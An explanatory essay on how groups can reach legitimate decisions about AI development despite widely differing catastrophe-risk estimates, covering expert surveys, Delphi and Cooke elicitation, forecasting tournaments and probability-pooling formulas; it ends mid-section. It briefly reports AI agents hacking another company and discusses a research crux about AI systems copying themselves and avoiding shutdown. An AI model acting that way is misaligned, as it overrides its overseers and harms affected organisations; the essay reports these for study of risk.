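# Turning conflicting AI risk estimates into a legitimate collective decision

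## What is being decided, and how far apart are the estimates?

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about whether it could cause a catastrophe, but decisions about building it affect everyone. The collective choice problem is how a group with very different estimates of a risk can reach one decision that those who lose the argument have some reason to accept. Available procedures include structured surveys of experts, formulas for combining probabilities, votes, bargaining between rival outlooks, and panels of citizens drawn by lottery.

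A developer wants to train or release a more capable AI system. The system might cause a catastrophe, but it might also lower the chance of other catastrophes, for instance by helping researchers make vaccines against a new pandemic. Somebody has to permit or refuse the development. Either decision binds people who had no part in making it, leaving them exposed to the risk or without the protection.

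Companies and governments already make choices of this kind. The AI developer Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that were already released. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of experts, mentions both episodes. The experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

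### The estimates in 2026

That survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the most systematic recent source of figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, which have mostly covered geopolitical questions.

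The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question was about AI directly causing a global catastrophe, meaning that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers. The middle row, which has no assumption about progress, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
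|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the same group's median answer under a different assumption, so the differences between rows are not disagreements among experts. Changing the assumption alone changes the figure for 2100 by a factor of five. Two people who agree on how dangerous a given kind of AI would be can therefore report very different risks because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. In the 2025 results, the average expert put the chance of rapid progress at 23%.

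In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists accepted that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that happened.

A median also hides the spread around it. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Asked what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered, the top quarter of experts said more than half and the bottom quarter less than 10%. On catastrophe the gap can be far larger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants whom the organizers brought together because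 they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group 0.12%. That is a ratio of more than 160 to one, though the selection guaranteed a wide gap. A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced a milder split, with medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters on an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

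Estimates are much higher for smaller harms. The ninth wave also covered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The typical expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at only 2%, so a "chance of AI disaster" means little unless the size of the disaster is specified.

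Public statements range more widely still. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans at roughly 50% in a TIME essay, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put it above 10% within the next decade (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

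Part of this gap exists because the estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Huang's estimate of zero only covers the period to 2030, for which the median LEAP expert gives 0.3%, and a person could accept a figure near zero for 2030 while expecting a large risk over the century. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. But LeCun and Irving are both talking about extinction, neither sets an early deadline, and their estimates are still very far apart.

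Irving expects the disputes behind these numbers to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. If that is right, waiting for the experts to agree means letting development continue by default. A group that wants to make that decision deliberately has to do so while its members still disagree.

### From a probability to a choice

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe is 2% considers it as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of fifty. Two careful people can hold different credences after reading the same evidence. It is also unclear whether a single number can express what anyone knows about such an unfamiliar risk. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, estimates the risk at 10% to 20% but calls all such figures wild guesses.

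Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A 2% chance of an event that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, has an expected toll of 16 million deaths. In this simple case either nobody dies or 800 million people do, so 16 million deaths is not a possible outcome. The figure is useful for comparing this risk with other risks and with the benefits of taking it.

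A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Every LEAP figure above comes from such a rule, because "the median expert" means the middle estimate when all the estimates are put in order. The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. On some questions, Murphy and colleagues reported averages instead, so that the probabilities of the different scenarios would add up to 100%.

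An imaginary panel of five shows how much the outcome can depend on the formula. Its members put the chance that a proposed AI development causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. These numbers are invented, but they cover much of the range of real estimates, from about the level of the skeptical group in the adversarial collaboration to somewhat below Irving's 50%. They don't reflect how many people hold each view.

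Suppose all five members agree that the development would cut the chance of an equally deadly war or pandemic by three percentage points. In expectation, that would save three percent of 800 million lives, or 24 million. Each member can compare that with the expected deaths from the development itself.

| Member's credence in catastrophe | Expected deaths from the development | Verdict against 24 million lives saved |
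|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | Permit |
| 0.5% | 4 million | Permit |
| 2% | 16 million | Permit |
| 10% | 80 million | Refuse |
| 40% | 320 million | Refuse |

The same individual estimates can lead the panel to opposite decisions, depending on how it combines them. The development goes ahead if the panel adopts its median, 2%, but not if it adopts its average, 10.52%, which puts the expected toll at about 84 million.

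The three-point benefit is also invented, and probably too large. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% with no assumption about AI progress, and at 15% if progress is rapid. For AI catastrophes the figures were 5% and 10%, which leaves about five points for everything else in both cases. Medians of separate questions can't be subtracted exactly, so this only weakly suggests that the typical expert doesn't expect rapid AI progress to reduce the other dangers by much. The institute left the wider benefits of AI to its next wave, so the ninth-wave figures mainly cover the risks.

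### Three separate disagreements

Arguments about AI risk usually sound like disagreements about a probability, but often they are also about how bad the harm would be or who may decide. The people arguing do not always notice which of these they disagree about.

People disagree about how likely harm is because they disagree about the facts and how to interpret them. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun blames this and similar incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed test environments, and calls them "totally preventable". Someone who sees the same incidents as early signs of systems that people cannot control will give a higher estimate of the risk. Better evidence could in principle bring the two estimates together.

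How bad the harm would be is also partly a factual question, but the answer soon depends on values. Suppose the panel member at 0.5%, who was ready to permit the development, comes to think that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The expected death toll rises from 4 million to 40 million, well above the 24 million lives saved, so the member now refuses with the same credence as before. That change turns the panel's three-to-two majority from permitting to refusing. A member who also counted the loss of all future generations would refuse at far lower credences.

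Even if all five members settled on 2% and on the same view of the stakes, they could still disagree about who may decide. They could dispute whether a company or a national government may impose a 2% risk on the whole world, and on whose behalf. Constantin quotes the researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon does think the danger is grave, but here he is complaining about the lack of consent, and that complaint would have some force even at 1%. On the other side of the question, Huang prefers existing laws to new AI regulation. Restrictions also raise the question of who may decide, because the foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June had no vote in the government that cut them off.

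The distinction matters for choosing a procedure. Good forecasting can narrow a dispute about likelihood, but it cannot determine how much worse extinction is than the death of a tenth of humanity, or give anyone the authority to run the risk.

### Legitimacy and how to test for it

A procedure is legitimate if it gives the people bound by a decision a reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The losing side in a fair election has such a reason, even if they think the winner did not deserve to win. Legitimacy is different from correctness, since a properly constituted body may get the answer wrong. An engineer who secretly sabotages a dangerous system may also make the correct call without any standing to make it for others. Obedience is not enough to show legitimacy, because people often comply with decisions only because they have no alternative.

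This standard is demanding for AI because the reason has to reach both people who believe that permission risks their children's lives and people who believe that refusal gives up cures and protection because of a fantasy. Three tests help to judge whether a procedure comes close to meeting the standard.

A procedure should produce accurate estimates. No one would survive to check a forecast of human extinction that came true, so evidence of accuracy has to come from questions whose outcomes people can observe. Superforecasters earned their name by predicting such outcomes well, but it is uncertain how far their skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

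People bound by the decision should have **a fair say** in it, which means they can contribute their views and those views get a weight that others could justify to them. LEAP does not try to meet this test. Its designers sought out the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, which is a sensible way to inform a decision but not enough to authorize it.

**Resistance to capture** means preventing any participant or faction from controlling the collective result out of proportion to its fair weight, whether through extreme reports or through control of the procedure. In the example panel, the member at 0.1% decides for all five if any member may go ahead alone, and the member at 40% decides if any member has a veto. People already raise suspicions about motives in the public argument. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Coxon stressed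 that he had left Anthropic before his shares vested and had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

Improving a procedure on one of these tests can make it worse on another. For the smaller harm event, the public's estimate is 35% and the superforecasters' is 70%. Giving the public's estimate equal weight would lower the group's figure, making it less accurate if the superforecasters are right. But if officials leave out the public's estimate, they owe people an explanation of why decisions that affect them should be based on a number most of them don't believe.

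## How are expert estimates gathered, and does discussion bring them closer?

Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts. The plan matters because experts' answers can change with the wording of a question, the first number someone mentions and that person's seniority. Engineers and climate scientists have used such procedures for decades to estimate quantities they could not measure directly. The procedures differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and whether their answers are weighted by their accuracy on a test.

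### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the arguments for the high and low ones. The experts then revise their estimates in private, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stabilize or the planned rounds are complete. Because the experts don't know who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without repercussions. But the process is slow. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and a US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and several years.

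The summary also shows everyone the median, so people may drift toward it without having learned anything. Suppose the members of the example panel, with credences of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, each move halfway toward the median of 2% after every round. After one round the credences are 1.05%, 1.25%, 2%, 6% and 21%, and the average has dropped from 10.52% to 6.26%. After four rounds the average is 2.53%, while the median is still 2%. The average is then below the three-point benefit of the proposed development, so a panel that decides by its average would switch from refusing to permitting although nobody had offered a new argument.

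The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that adds group discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adopts it for AI. Experts study the question and make a first estimate alone, then discuss one another's estimates and reasons. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine only the second set. The discussion can expose a misread question or missing evidence, but experts don't have to agree and can keep their original estimates.

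Each estimate has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The panel member at 10% might answer 10%, 2%, 30% and 80%. The protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level because people who must give a 90% range tend to make it much too narrow.

Neither procedure checks whether an expert estimates well. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, included such a check in the "classical model", which he set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Organizers mix the questions they care about with calibration questions, whose answers they know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer has, in the expert's judgment, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If those percentages are right, out of 20 calibration questions, about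 one answer should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. The score drops steeply as misses increase, as the table shows for misses split equally above and below the range.

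| Answers outside the expert's 90% range, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0000014 |

A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by giving ranges wide enough to contain anything. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. Because calibration scores can differ by many powers of ten, one or two people may end up with nearly all the influence. Experts are then far from having an equal say, but organizers can justify this more easily than influence based on rank because every expert took the same test.

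Researchers still disagree about whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. In a study using Cooke's protocol, twenty-two specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the published performance-weighted median was close to the median Lorenz and Fritz got by weighting the experts equally.

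### Why catastrophes lack calibration questions

A useful calibration question draws on the same knowledge as the question of interest and has an answer that can be checked soon. For example, ice specialists can estimate ice losses that satellites have already measured. Nobody can set a similar test for AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to ask about.

Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 90%. If ten years do pass without one, that favors the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to one, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

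Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies are lacking. A proxy is a question that resolves sooner, such as how well an AI system will do on a mathematics test in two years. Such questions are easy to grade, but someone who predicts test scores well may not be good at predicting whether AI will kill people.

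### How researchers have used these methods on AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run from September to November 2025. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so that they could express uncertainty. Before revising their answers, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments.

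Experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no extra measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Experts gave every risk a lower estimate assuming affordable precautions, but five stayed above 10%. The median LEAP expert gave a global catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies defined catastrophe. In the Delphi study it could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or serious damage to democracy, while LEAP's question required the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

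After three rounds, the experts mostly agreed about who is extremely vulnerable to AI risks, but they still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method exposed such disagreements without resolving them. They also distinguish disputes that better evidence could settle, such as which groups a risk will affect, from disputes about responsibility, which depend largely on values. More rounds probably wouldn't settle the disputes about responsibility.

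Another approach is to break a risk into pieces that experts find easier to judge. Murray and colleagues propose estimating the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. With invented figures, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts with a 5% success rate and do $200,000 of damage per success would cost $10 million a year. If AI doubled each of the four factors, the total would rise sixteenfold, to $160 million. Breaking the risk down lets experts see which factors they disagree about, but their disagreements also multiply. If one expert's estimate of every factor is twice another's, their totals differ sixteenfold.

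Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models and had human experts estimate the values in one of them, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The researchers defined each level by the hardest task an AI system could solve on a standard cybersecurity test. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds of private estimates.

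The nine experts' estimates varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The experts also differed in how they responded to being outliers. An expert who is far from the group has some reason to give a wider range, so the researchers measured how strongly each expert's distance from the group correlated with the width of their range. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert estimated a factor with AI assistance at only a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

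This kind of model is harder to build for a loss of control over AI. Police and security firms have records of ransomware attacks that can serve as a baseline, but no such records exist for AI systems escaping human control. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that a detailed breakdown will leave out some routes to harm that an expert judging the whole risk might have considered.

Estimates also depend on who is on the panel. In an earlier study of AI and malware, two human panels answered the same questions, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Even a careful procedure may therefore produce a different number with another group of qualified people.

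### Language models as panellists

Language models could make elicitation cheap enough to repeat. Lorenz and Fritz had models play every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator's. Each panel had five "personas", instructions to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. To test accuracy, the researchers hid known results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panels to estimate them. For the two leading models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.91 and 0.98. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the benchmarks and AI systems, so the panels were using knowledge of those systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

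The models did worse on the questions that matter most for catastrophic risk. Their estimates were close to those of human experts for familiar conditions but diverged for distant years and open-ended quantities. Murray and colleagues report that in the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together in the risk model, such gaps could make the estimated total increase in risk more than ten times smaller.

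Agreement within a panel of models can also mislead, because five personas running on one model are closer to one opinion than to five. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after feedback.

Human panels also converge, though less completely than model panels. Lorenz and Fritz found that after human ransomware experts discussed a narrow, well-defined technical question, a measure of the spread between their estimates fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. For the model panels, the researchers consider the first-round spread a better guide to uncertainty than the final one, because feedback narrows the spread whether or not the estimates become more accurate.

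### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow disagreements about the risk of human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organizers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's forecasts and arguments before its members gave their final numbers. Participants could win money for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

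For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organizers could reward accuracy directly. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The reasoning is that if the others are trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to study the evidence carefully. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions with known outcomes. Forecasters randomly assigned to the method were as accurate as those rewarded based on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

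Reciprocal scoring is limited when group members share a mistake or know one another's opinions. If the panel member whose own estimate is 40% expects the others' median to be 2%, they should predict 2% to earn the reward, whatever the evidence. In the tournament, people gave their own forecasts separately, so holding an unusual view carried no penalty. But the reciprocal score did not directly reward anyone for being right about 2100 either.

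Rose Hadshar gives the final median forecasts for AI in an account written with the institute. Catastrophe means the same as in LEAP's question, and extinction means a population below 5,000. The lower two rows cover the fifth of each group that was best at predicting other participants' forecasts.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
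| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Accounts of the tournament often confuse these figures with others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median estimates for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, and that those for extinction were 6% and 1%. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that is only the AI experts' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'. Other ways of combining the same forecasts give different results.

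People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. If that skill indicates good judgement about the distant future, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' views. There were also only five top-scoring AI experts.

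Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during the months of discussion. They suggest that participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where no result would arrive to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts need not reflect bias, since someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive with much more powerful systems would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

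Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One wrote that written threads with long delays were a poor way to explore such complicated questions, and that calls might have worked better. Another had often forgotten the subject by the time a reply came. Experts and superforecasters had been working for months before they met, and many had lost energy by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

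The two sides disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, or what people would do about it, rather than how soon it will arrive. After the tournament, the organizers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully substitute for human labor exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, though the first figure in each pair was for extinction caused by AI and the second was for extinction from any cause. Assuming the same technology therefore reduced the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' only from about nine to six.

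The two groups were much closer on priorities. Hadshar and the institute compared how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could give AI a low chance of causing extinction and still think that too few people were working on it.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated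 members of the public.

Superforecasters and experts had equal overall scores but made different mistakes. Both groups expected clean technologies to advance faster than they did and AI to advance more slowly, but superforecasters underestimated AI by more. Across four AI milestones, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

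This is some reason to lean toward the experts on how fast AI will develop, and the superforecasters' own answers imply that faster development raises the risk. It is a weaker reason to accept the experts' estimate of extinction risk, because the four milestones belong to the same rapid trend and so aren't independent tests. A system that can win a mathematics medal would also need several further steps before it could cause deaths.

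Cooke's approach would give more weight to the people who did best on the 38 questions. This would hardly help here, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about the risks up to 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly toward either alarm or calm. The results are compatible with either group being right about those risks.

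Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This result counts less against the forecasters because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Always predicting no change scores well until a rare event occurs, which is when an accurate forecast matters most. Combining people's forecasts did improve accuracy, and the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

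### The adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents try to work out exactly where they disagree. Saeri and colleagues suggest it for disputes that a Delphi study leaves unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute held one with 22 people after the tournament. The concerned group, all experts, estimated a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, estimated 0.12%.

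Participants worked together to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would discover AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how each possible answer would change their views. By these estimates, learning the answer would on average close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

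An example with invented numbers shows why even a well-chosen question may do so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and sees a 30% chance that evaluators will find such abilities. They would move to 34% if evaluators did and 14% if not. A skeptic puts the risk at 0.12%, sees a 10% chance of that finding, and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%. A positive finding raises both estimates and widens the gap to about 33 points, while a negative one narrows it to about 14. The expected gap is 19.7 points by the concerned participant's odds, almost the same as the current 19.9. It is 15.9 by the skeptic's odds, because the skeptic expects a negative finding that would lead the other person to lower their estimate. Each side thinks the evidence will probably favor its own view, so neither has much reason to move beforehand.

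The two groups made similar short-term forecasts, and they were also fairly close on a much longer and broader question. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Their remaining disagreement was about the risk this century. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond to trouble, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting such an unusual claim. The concerned group thought that a new kind of intelligence made past experience a poor guide. Each side understood the other's arguments reasonably well, so misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain why they failed to converge.

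A question that resolves by 2030 can test these background assumptions only indirectly. Further discussion is therefore a doubtful reason to delay decisions about AI development, unless it is likely to produce a new kind of evidence.

### Wording and anchoring

Some apparent disagreements come from how a question is worded. In the ransomware study, a briefing sheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five personas on each model panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the written reasons. When they reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Without the written reasons, the gap might have looked like a real disagreement about ransomware.

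The definition of a catastrophe can also affect the results. Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion in pilot tests, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the harms on their list already cost more than $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below the 10% line used in their headline result. If a regulator treated 10% as a legal limit, the people who designed the questionnaire would in effect decide some of the cases.

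Anchoring is the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. The tournament's organizers saw an example in a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. The organizers later showed people from the same sample some examples of very unlikely events and let them answer in the form "1 in X". These estimates were about a million times lower, or roughly 1 in 20 million.

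The two versions differed in both format and examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Percentages may lead people to choose numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of freak accidents may lead them to think the right answer is tiny. The effect is so large that it is hard to treat the public's first answer as a settled belief. This is a problem for a group that must give each member a fair say, because whoever chooses the answer format could influence the result more than thousands of respondents.

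Experts who have thought about AI risk for years probably depend less on such cues. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued this in a personal comment on the institute's announcement, adding that superforecasters are also more used to probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey would greatly change the experts' estimates. If the format lowered estimates by a factor of a thousand, a median of 2% would become one in 50,000. To measure the effect on experts, researchers would have to randomly assign them to the two formats and vary the examples separately from the format.

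## How can many probabilities be combined into one?

Experts usually still disagree when an elicitation ends, but a decision about an AI development often requires a single figure. Forecasters mostly combine the estimates with one of three pooling rules: the linear pool, the geometric pool or the median rule. When every estimate lies between 10% and 90%, the three rules tend to give results within a few percentage points of one another. Estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly lower and much more spread out, so the results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

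### The formulas

The linear pool is the arithmetic average. If n people report the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, each is 1/n. For the example panel, with credences of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, the linear pool is the average of 10.52%.

The geometric pool uses odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The group multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

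O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then P = O/(1 + O)

The panel's odds are about 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.67. The fifth root of their product is 0.0238, which gives a pooled probability of 2.3%. The weighted version raises each person's odds to the power of their weight before multiplying them. Some writers call the method logarithmic pooling or "averaging the log odds", because taking logarithms turns the product into an average.

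The median rule adopts the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two if the number of people is even. For the panel, the median is 2%. With the running example's three-point benefit, the panel permits the development under the median rule and the geometric pool, but not under the linear pool.

On a single yes-or-no question, all three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which is sometimes a mistake. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine climate experts who all put an event at 90%, each because of different private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%. Multiplicative pooling, which is meant for such cases, multiplies the odds without taking a root, then divides out the extra copies of the odds that everyone started from. If those starting odds were b,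 the pooled odds are o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ / bⁿ⁻¹. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) calculate in *Every pooling rule has its world* that two people who started at 50% and each moved to 80% on independent evidence should together be at 94%.

This method is hard to use for AI catastrophe because the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the panel's members all started at 5%, multiplicative pooling gives 0.1%. It gives 4.2% if they started at 2%, and 42% if they started at 1%. Lower starting points give higher results because a member who rose from 1% to 40%, for example, must have found very strong evidence. Nobody knows of a starting point that all AI experts shared. The experts also read many of the same papers, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence several times.

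Hardly anyone would accept a 49% chance of catastrophe, so the threshold for a public decision is much lower than 50%. This makes the choice of formula matter more. For two equally weighted estimates, Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear and geometric pools always fall on the same side of 50%, but they can fall on opposite sides of a lower threshold. If two advisers estimate 0.1% and 10%, the linear pool is 5.05% and the geometric pool is 1.04%, so only the linear pool exceeds the 3% threshold.

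### How far can one estimate move the result?

The table shows what happens to the panel's result when a single member changes their estimate.

| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.52% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 10.50% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Lowest estimate falls to zero | 10.50% | 0% | 2% |
| Highest estimate rises from 40% to 99% | 22.3% | 6.1% | 2% |

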